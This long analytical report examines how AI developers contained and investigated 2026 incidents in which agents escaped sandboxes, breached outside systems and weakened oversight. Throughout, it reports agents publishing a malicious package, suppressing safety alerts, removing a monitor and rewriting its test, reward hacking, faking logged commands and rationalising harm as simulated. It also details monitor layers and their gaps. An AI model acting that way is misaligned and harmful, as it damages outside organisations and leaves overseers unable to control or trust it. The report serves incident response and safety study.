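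Much of this still applies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop discussed better control of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. The TechRadar article recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential that staff can revoke, and verifying what an agent says about itself. OpenAI's agents shared one Artifactory credential in May, so revoking it would have affected many other research jobs.

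The rule against approving one's own work fits the October cases especially well. On 6 October the agents removed a safeguard and rewrote the test that protected it, which a company would not normally let an employee do without a second reviewer. OpenAI already keeps one monitor out of its agents' reach. According to SMARTmania, monitoring for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, runs in the service that processes the model's requests. Monitoring is easier to leave out of evaluations, because OpenAI does not require it for weaker models such as GPT-6 Luna. In several earlier cases, monitoring covered an agent but not the software it had launched.

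The comparison with insiders fails because many copies of a model can run at once. Dismissing a dishonest employee removes most of the risk, but a developer that ends one run still has the same model working in all its others. Few insider programmes plan for hundreds of near-identical employees who start work together and share what they find, as the agents did in July. ExecutiveGov reports that isolating a single machine may not contain even one agent, because the agent can act through several connected services.

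Investigators of insiders also look for motives, such as debt or a grievance, and employers expect the threat of punishment to restrain most staff. Probably neither idea applies to a model. Investigators can read a model's chain of thought, which gives them evidence they would never have about a person, though that record may be incomplete. They also have to examine the developer's training choices, because a developer produces a model's habits by rewarding them over millions of attempts, whereas an employer may only have hired the wrong person.

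A label such as "improper usage" also describes how an incident happened, not how serious it is. An insider plan might have given the message board a category and a responsible team in May, which would have been an improvement. But if that team had then ranked incidents by the amount of data lost, the message board would still have been near the bottom.

### Ranking the behaviour itself

US agencies have begun to define these events by what the agent did. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures,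 including those that set the limits of a task or protect human oversight. The AI system is the source of an SI control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the system is the target. One event can be both.

This definition does not require a flaw, a loss of data or an outsider. It would probably have covered the message board in May, because OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Someone could still have argued that a few notes were not "significant".

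It is harder to say whether the October cases were "uninstructed", the agencies' word for actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The more natural reading is that they were, because no person had asked either agent to weaken the monitoring. But the researcher had told one agent to send no messages, the user had told the other to copy a version without a monitor, and OpenAI said that both "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission" to weaken the monitoring. A company that wanted to record fewer incidents could therefore defend the view that both agents were instructed.

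The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the definition excludes them. This exclusion makes sense for finding the cause, because an attacker supplied the instruction and the methods for investigating breaches apply. The TechRadar article calls the exclusion a blind spot, because a victim suffers the same damage whether or not an attacker supplied the instruction.

The practices also call for severity scoring and for checks on similar agents. OpenAI already ranks behaviour by severity in one setting. When it introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for "higher-severity misaligned behavior" as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff must therefore have some way to judge how bad an action is without waiting for a loss. Press accounts of the October cases do not mention whether OpenAI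 used the same ranking to assign those cases a tier.

NIST may build the distinction into its main guidance. It is considering splitting SP 800-61 into a Part A for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The Hugging Face intrusion would belong in both parts. If each part has its own scale, responders will need to score such an event on both scales and act on the higher score, because a low breach score did not indicate safety in May.

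## Does containment come before root-cause analysis?

The standard advice in security is to contain an incident first and explain it later, because most incidents get worse while people study them. In NIST's 2012 guide, Cichonski and colleagues list six things to weigh when choosing how to contain one:

- the damage or theft that could still happen
- the need to preserve evidence
- which services have to stay available
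- the time and resources the step takes
- whether it would contain the incident fully or only in part
- how long it is meant to last, from a few hours to permanently

They also advise organisations to work out a strategy for each major type of incident in advance.

Some security teams delay containment to watch an intruder and collect evidence. Cichonski and colleagues call this dangerous, since the intruder may gain more access or attack other systems, and an organisation that knowingly allowed this may be liable. They accept watching only if the team has moved the intruder into a sandbox and consulted the legal department first. OpenAI let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June and reports no closer monitoring of the agents over the following week, so it took on the risk of delayed containment without the benefit.

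Containing an incident before finding its cause also makes sense for a model, but containment can mean anything from ending one run to halting a company's most advanced research for weeks. If staff don't know the cause, they can't tell which other runs share it, so they have a reason to stop more work. Root-cause analysis then helps show what can safely restart.

### What can a developer stop?

The table lists steps from narrow to broad. Developers rarely report how a step affected the evidence, so the columns on those effects are mostly inferences from how such systems work.

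| Step | Evidence it helps preserve | Evidence it may destroy or hide |
|---|---|---|
| End one run | The transcript, if the developer stores it outside the sandbox | Files and running programs inside the sandbox |
| Revoke credentials | Logs of how agents used them | What the agents would have done with them next |
| Cut network access | The machines' current state, since they stay on | Where the agents were sending data, and any files they kept outside |
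| Disable a test | Records of past runs | The chance to reproduce the behaviour, until staff build a safe copy of the test |
| Lock the weights | The exact checkpoint that misbehaved | Nothing, if investigators keep their access |
| Stop derivative models | Checkpoints that show whether later models share the behaviour | How further training would have changed it |
| Pause all tool use by the most capable models | The current state of every affected system | Ordinary behaviour to compare with the incident |

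Developers can also pause a single session. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done so far, pauses the session if the agent seems to be getting around a limit, and alerts the user. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This causes little disruption, but it leaves the decision to resume with the person who most wants the task finished.

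Cleaning up after an incident tends to destroy more evidence than stopping it does. In July, OpenAI reimaged the machines it knew agents had compromised, replacing their software with a clean copy. It took more care with the files agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI says staff used a controlled process to preserve those files and remove them from public view. The files contained the credentials that led responders to Hugging Face. If staff had deleted the files, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn whom its agents had attacked.

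OpenAI also stopped a wide range of work straight away. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) says the company paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 20 July it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Staff restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided for each workload whether it could resume, giving priority to safety and alignment work. Many workloads that used Astra were still waiting in mid-August.

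The August post also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs stayed on hold after that, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

### The 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's rule for severe alerts, the paged teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At that point they only need to know whether the alert is real, not what caused it.

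Sending the alert has its own 30-minute target, so a run could continue for an hour and still meet both targets. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first got internal data out of its servers. An hour is long enough for a theft like that one, though it is short compared with the whole attack, which lasted days.

At first, the rule applied to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during training and evaluations that involved tools. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking ability and extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. Under OpenAI's own text, people decide whether to pause the work over unresolved problems, although CyberScoop, a security news site, wrote that the pause would be automatic.

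Some automatic pauses did come later. NDTV Profit summarises an OpenAI post of 29 October, which describes four layers of monitoring, each more thorough than the one before:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes examine a model's internal activity and flag anything that might be a concern. OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of what the probes clear, to find out what they miss.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use for signs of deception or unauthorised action.
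3. An investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events, and can run code in isolation to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work such as training and evaluations, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records, then determines whether to alert a person.

High-priority alerts now typically reach staff within 15 minutes of a check, and some critical ones can pause the workload during the investigation. The probes don't cover frontier training runs or internal coding agents, which the reviewing model checks at the end of each turn or when an agent summarises its earlier work. In October OpenAI was still moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes, so a long turn could delay detection.

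OpenAI replayed the July agents' recorded behaviour through this system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Those figures seem to refer to escapes on 9 July, but agents had already reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, more than three days before the breach. The replay may therefore have missed the earliest sign.

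### The pause of September 2026

A better test came on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during a training run. According to NDTV Profit, monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

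That was a very broad response to an incident much milder than July's, but it makes sense if one unexpected route to the internet is a sign of others.

OpenAI's pause ended on 1 October, and the company gave the details on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the post as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed 11 days after the pause began. Training restarted with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

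Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in OpenAI's own services, and used them to leave sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to The Tribune, the company said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors. That does not rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would detect, so the restart depended on monitoring as well as isolation.

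Outsiders had found problems with that monitoring. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that a separate pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

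In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that stops jobs faster by halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene (OpenAI, *Control Room*). According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), a research job that uses agents must have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run, and it receives an ID from Control Room. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the ID, and the request fails if a monitor has cancelled the ID. If Control Room itself goes down, every request fails, so an outage would stop research instead of leaving it unsupervised.

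OpenAI should be less likely to overlook a running copy of a model, as it did until 29 July, because every job has to register. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system decides to intervene, and on 19 July more than five hours passed between the alert and the first stops. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying process may keep running without model output. That could preserve its files for investigators, but a script the agent had already started might also keep running. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs, or how many of the alarms were false.

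### How did Anthropic respond in July and August?

Anthropic started without an alert. It went looking for incidents after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the sequence:

- **Thursday 23 July:** Staff began to review transcripts of past evaluations. The same day they found some in which Claude, Anthropic's model, may have reached the internet, and stopped all cyber evaluations.
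- **Friday 24 July:** They identified all three incidents.
- **Monday 27 July:** Anthropic notified Irregular, which had supplied the test environments, and the three affected organisations. It had not managed to reach one of them by the end of the month.
- **Thursday 30 July:** It published its account.

Anthropic stopped the evaluations because it suspected incidents, a day before it identified them. The review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, the earliest in April.

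The halt could only prevent new cases. In one earlier incident, Claude had extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Those credentials might have worked until their owner changed them, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. Notifying the organisations was therefore part of containment, and the three days Anthropic took to do so after finding the incidents look like the weakest part of the response. Anthropic may have needed some of that time to work out who owned the systems.

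Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the next steps. The company had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring that a model trains on, for several weeks. During the pause it built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched recent internal evaluations for escapes and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling, though models had used various misconfigurations.

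By 31 August internal and external cyber evaluations were running again. Anthropic now asked outside testers to:

- check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed
- have the model try to escape under close supervision before testing begins
- confirm that the task can be solved
- tell the model what it may and may not touch
- monitor runs in real time, and end any run that goes out of bounds

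Most reinforcement learning had also resumed, but some high-risk environments were still on hold, either for human review or for a newer version of the classifier.

The same post describes an earlier freeze on changes to training environments, which took place in April, before the July investigation, and had a different purpose. Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that a fraction of runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It stopped all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. A freeze like this keeps new faults out of training and the setup unchanged while staff look for old ones, but it doesn't stop a model from acting.

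In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking. It changed the training environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned the behaviour. Security teams can similarly restore a damaged system from a backup, but they can't return a human intruder to an earlier state. If the developer keeps a checkpoint from the discarded training, investigators can still study it.

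### When is stopping worth the cost?

A responder can compare the harm a stop would probably prevent with what the stop would cost. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × r × H > C

Here p is the chance that harm will follow if the activity continues, H is the size of that harm, r is the share of it that stopping would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. The figures in the examples below are invented.

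Suppose an unchecked agent would do $10 million of damage, and a long pause of its run would prevent 80% of that and cost $50,000. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 50,000 ÷ 8,000,000, or about 0.6%. Now suppose that pausing every advanced model for 11 days costs $20 million and would prevent 80% of a possible $500 million in harm. The threshold rises to 5%. Slight suspicion can justify pausing one run, but a company-wide pause needs stronger evidence or much higher stakes. On 20 September OpenAI already knew that one model had got out, but not whether other runs had a similar opening.

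The most common objection to stopping early is false alarms. Suppose only one of 200 alerts is real. A 30-minute check costs $1,000 and clears 90% of the false alerts, leaving about 21 alerts unresolved. A half-hour pause costs $2,000 in lost research, while a long pause costs $50,000, including $10,000 for a full investigation. A stop prevents less harm the longer the real problem has continued.

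| Policy | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running until a full investigation confirms the problem | $0.45 million | $2 million (20%) | $1.55 million |
| Check for 30 minutes, then pause whatever is unresolved | $1.25 million | $7 million (70%) | $5.75 million |
| Pause at once, and resume whatever the check clears | $1.65 million | $8 million (80%) | $6.35 million |

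With these numbers, pausing first is slightly better than OpenAI's August rule, but it would be worse if each half-hour pause cost more than $5,000. Both are far better than waiting for confirmation, even though 199 of the 200 alerts are false.

The example assumes that responders never dismiss the real alert when they check it. If they dismissed it half the time, the net benefit of the August rule would fall to about $2.3 million. An accurate check is therefore worth more than the half hour saved by pausing first. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes made this mistake, dismissing its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in training for longer. It was tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

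Pauses take time away from research, but neither company has quantified that loss. OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. A long pause can also delay safety research that would make the next incident less likely. However, much of the harm falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set H too low and pause too rarely.

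Some researchers may want to let an agent continue to see what it would do. This argument is weaker for a model than for a human intruder, because the developer can save the checkpoint and run it again in a sealed copy of the environment. The rerun might go differently, though, because in July the behaviour depended partly on what hundreds of agents wrote to one another. Saving the messages, prompts and tool settings along with the checkpoint would help to reproduce the original conditions.

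During training, penalising a model for revealing misconduct can teach it to hide the misconduct. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed agents doing this. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, and keeps the sample in training. Training can also continue before every investigation is finished. As a result, the model may keep earning reward for the flagged behaviour. In a serious case, pausing the whole run is safer because it stops the learning without penalising honest reasoning.

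### Should a restart wait for the cause?

Both companies restarted some work before they fully understood what had gone wrong. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on what counts as the cause. Investigators can often find out quickly how a model got out of a sandbox, but explaining why it did so may take months of research that requires running the model. If a company had to explain the model's behaviour before restarting anything, its work could stop indefinitely.

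Closing the known route is not enough, however. After the 7 July resumption, agents were back on the internet within about a day. OpenAI had much better grounds for resuming on 1 October, because it had attacked the repaired environment with its own agents and barred internet access. A developer that doesn't know why a model misbehaved needs evidence that the environment will contain the model if it misbehaves again.

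The standard for resuming training should be stricter than for resuming evaluations, because training can build a fault into the model. On 31 August Anthropic still had open questions about why its models had acted as they did, and it suspected that flawed training environments had contributed. If so, resuming most reinforcement learning was riskier than resuming evaluations. Anthropic reduced that risk by keeping some of the riskiest environments paused until a person had reviewed them.

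OpenAI used a staged restart in August. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour. The large run began on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. The staged restart did not prevent the incident of 20 September, although the new monitoring detected it quickly.

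The 1 October restart had a similar limit. On 3 October an OpenAI agent suppressed safety alerts, and on 6 October another removed a monitor. OpenAI had mainly tested whether agents could escape to the internet or communicate across boundaries, and these agents did neither. It is unclear whether the September pause had covered this kind of coding work, or whether a longer pause would have revealed the problem.

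## How is the root cause of model behaviour established?

When a model misbehaves, the cause may be an identifiable change, such as a new instruction or a faulty server setting, which staff can undo to see whether the behaviour stops. Or the cause may be a tendency the model picked up over millions of attempts in training, with no clear starting date. Three well-known investigations in 2025 traced the behaviour to identifiable changes. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026 mostly involve learned behaviour, which takes longer to explain and may never be fully explained.

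### Causes that staff could undo

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI explained a few days later that a code update had put old instructions back into the bot's prompt for about 16 hours. The underlying model had not changed. The instructions encouraged Grok to offend politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist users. To find the lines responsible, xAI removed instructions and compared the results, a procedure called ablation.

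Anthropic had a harder case that summer, when three overlapping faults made Claude give some users noticeably worse answers for several weeks. In a postmortem that September, Anthropic explained that it had sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A configuration error on other servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug could make the software drop the most likely next word. The faults affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to one cause, but Anthropic could date the change that started each fault.

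OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, falls between the two kinds of cause. The flattery came from training, but it began with a particular update, and OpenAI could return users to the earlier version. In its follow-up that May, OpenAI suspected a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the reward that limited flattery. OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not claim to have separated the new reward's effect from those of the other changes.

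The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents did not follow such an update, so investigators had to search more widely for the cause. Ezell and colleagues' framework helps to organise the search by dividing possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. A transcript can reveal a cognitive error. To test a contextual factor, investigators can change the situation and run the model again. To investigate system factors, they need the training record or new training. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to make available logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools.

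### Reading the transcripts

Finding the relevant transcripts can be difficult. In September 2026, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of its models' break-ins that added a fourth incident, from January. Its July search had missed the transcripts of that incident, and staff found them in August while collecting material for METR's planned independent investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

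Investigators then number the model's actions and read the reasoning before each one to find where the run went wrong. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881. By action 67 it was about to commit to publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It published the package around action 1,400. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all probably run by security firms that scan new software. The model used credentials leaked by one of these machines to enter a live database.

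Throughout the run, Mythos 5 mostly wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation.

### Two accounts of the agents' motive

Chains of thought are also the main evidence of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the two published accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that stealing answers was a lesser aim.

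Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had a way to calculate the flag for any task, so they hardly needed answers after that. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool that check, and hoped that test records on Hugging Face would contain clues. OpenAI had not built the check, so an agent that submitted the calculated flag would have passed.

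Both accounts describe reward hacking, and OpenAI also reports that the models tampered with their outputs to trick the evaluator. The accounts may partly cover different periods, since agents in May really were looking for missing files, while Wijk and colleagues focused on the week of the attack. The scorer explanation seems better supported for the attack, because it is based on the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts, and it explains why agents kept searching after they had the flags.

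The difference affects what OpenAI should change. Blocking the agents' access to published solutions would remove the motive in OpenAI's account, but not the one that Wijk and colleagues describe. Telling the agents how the scorer worked might have ended their interest in Hugging Face, but only because they could then have cheated straight away.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a malicious change an agent had submitted to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the agent had given the change an innocent-looking label to deceive people. The reviewers corrected some mistakes and expect others remain.

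The reviewers also could not query the internal research model that led the attack or replay its decisions, because OpenAI had locked it down. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access either.

### The limits of stated reasoning

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude regularly called the real internet a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

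One experiment gave strong evidence against the earlier view. Anthropic showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only about 1% during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the context led it to interpret that evidence differently. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning".

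Investigators can also interrupt a saved run with a question and collect many answers. Mythos 5 answered differently depending on who it was told would read the answer. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question promised that its reply would be private. When it conceded a small chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

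The wording of a question can also produce the answer. Opus 4.7, the model in another of the incidents, said in 75% of replies that it had permission to attack a real company's website. When the investigators asked who exactly had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. These more specific questions may have made it think more carefully, or they may have signalled the expected answer.

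Anthropic therefore also examined the models' internal activity, using a tool that turns it into a written description. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the description contained a sign that they were real. But the tool can produce made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than these newer methods, mainly because researchers have more practice interpreting such reasoning and answers.

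An unreliable chain of thought can mislead automated monitors as well as investigators. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews runs after they finish, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. By contrast, in a third incident, involving an internal research model, the monitor flagged the run only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. Investigators should therefore read a transcript both with and without the reasoning.

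Even the record of an agent's actions may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the log showed one command while the machine ran another. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests.

### Replaying a decision and changing one condition

A replay tests an explanation without relying on what the model says about itself. Anthropic's method works roughly like this:

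1. Choose a point in the transcript just before a harmful action.
2. Run the model from that point many times to measure how often it goes ahead.
3. Edit one thing in the transcript, such as a piece of evidence or an instruction.
4. Run the edited version many times, with another model imitating the outside systems if the replay lasts several turns.
5. Compare the rates.

The edits had very different effects on the three models that Anthropic studied in depth. The figures are approximate where they come from charts.

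| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | Added evidence that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%, but acted outside the sandbox about as often as before (45%) |
| Mythos 5, same decision | Added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
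| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model, after recognising a real company | Replaced the company with a fictitious one | The share of replays in which it backed off fell from 5.5% to zero |
| Opus 4.7, on finding a real company's website | Added a record showing an established business | It acted against the site in 67% of replays, about the same as the original 69% |
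| Opus 4.7, same decision | Added a banner saying access was not permitted | The rate fell to 23%, mostly viewing without changing anything |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the website was real, so more evidence of this did not change its behaviour, but signs that it lacked permission did. Mythos 5 was harder to influence and could continue even after acknowledging that a target might be real. The same kind of misconfiguration had given all three models internet access, but a warning that restrained one might not have restrained another.

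Through the scope reminder, Anthropic also found what it calls a "momentum effect", in which the model's recent activity weakened an instruction within a few turns. A long run may therefore go wrong even if the original instructions were clear.

Replay can show that a good outcome was lucky. The internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed up to ten further actions from that point, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. If each group of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half the runs would still be continuing after 120 actions (0.945¹² ≈ 0.51). But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

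Anthropic also gave the same decisions to newer models. The table shows how often each declined to take the next harmful step.

| Model replayed | Mythos 5's transcript | Internal research model's transcript | Opus 4.7's transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that made the transcript | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | Just under 50% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

The newer models each had to continue from another model's actions, so these rates do not predict how they would behave from the start. Anthropic therefore built a simulated version of the test that could not be solved within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

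One problem with the simulation was that, in every harmful run, the model had written, correctly this time, that its surroundings were at least partly fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test.

Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than its other production models in all these simulations, but in its chart of sandbox escapes, an older model, Sonnet 4.6, tried to escape in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Mythos 5 was clearly the outlier in the hacking simulation, but less clearly so in the others.

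### Did impossible tasks cause the July attack?

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

If OpenAI counted each task once, the ratio of the two rates is

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

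An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. Because 93% is rounded, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51. If OpenAI counted every mention instead, the ratio would measure how much agents wrote about each task, and a few busy teams could account for much of it.

A ratio this large is hard to dismiss, but it does not prove that the tasks caused the behaviour. Time could explain part of the difference, because agents that are stuck on a task have longer to explore and find the board than agents that solve it and leave. Once on the board, agents with the same task formed teams, which kept attention on tasks already under discussion. Some tasks, solvable or not, may also have led agents to Artifactory by prompting them to look for other versions of a program.

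Whether a task is unsolved is also an imperfect measure of whether it is impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That is more than the 22% that no model has solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models sometimes passed tasks by another route when the intended one was impossible.

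Impossible tasks alone were not enough to make agents use the board. Only about 1,200 agents used it. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, so most of those agents would not have used the board.

A proper test would randomly assign agents solvable or impossible tasks, give them all the same amount of time, and compare how many in each group left their sandboxes. OpenAI does not report such a test. Anthropic came closer with its internal research model, which had lost access to its target partway through its task. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up within four turns of losing access in every replay. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried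 to abort, but the command did not work. It tried to abort seven more times during the run and broke into an outside organisation's systems. These cases suggest that the danger comes from tasks the agent can neither finish nor leave.

OpenAI's finding on reasoning effort is closer to an experiment because OpenAI set the limits itself. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. This fits OpenAI's view that persistence amplifies misalignment, but longer runs also gave agents more chances to find the board by accident.

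OpenAI also changed the agents' instructions and supporting software. In preliminary tests with the setup from its commercial products, the agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The tests don't show whether the instructions or the software caused the drop.

The effect of messages from other agents is the least tested part of OpenAI's explanation. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents on the board at the time of the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but wrote that it would help the others. Without a comparison group that had the same tasks but no board, it is impossible to say how many would have attacked Hugging Face on their own.

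### Tracing the behaviour back through training

Investigators trace a behaviour to its source by searching saved training runs for earlier forms of it, checking whether it earned reward, and measuring whether it became more common.

OpenAI found examples of workarounds that had earned reward. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It discovered a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, copied the original and received a positive score. In another, an agent had to make a post on a mock social media site show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time directly and also scored well.

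OpenAI then reviewed the chains of thought to estimate how common such behaviour was. Cheating increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident, and unauthorised probing of infrastructure increased during part of one run. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this habit came from training with an official collaboration tool, in which working with other agents was useful.

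This makes reward a plausible cause, but a rising rate is not conclusive. A model becomes more capable during training, so it may exploit more opportunities to cheat even if it is no more willing to. The counts also depend on what models wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI says the models were very explicit about attempts to deceive the scorer, which helps, but a review of this reasoning would tend to miss a model that cheated without mentioning it.

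Anthropic did the same kind of search but found that mild forms of biased reasoning became less common during Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, falling from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% late in the process. In a typical example, the model noticed it was breaking a rule but went ahead because the tests would not check for it. Because the rate did not rise, Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded such reasoning.

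Another behaviour seen in training resembled the PyPI incident more closely. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. Many of these episodes were computer-use tasks with mock websites, where a flaw blocked the intended solution. The model correctly said the websites were fake, and it guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts and invented financial details. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. This explanation is appealing, but Anthropic has not shown that these episodes led to the later incident, and the behaviour became less common during training.

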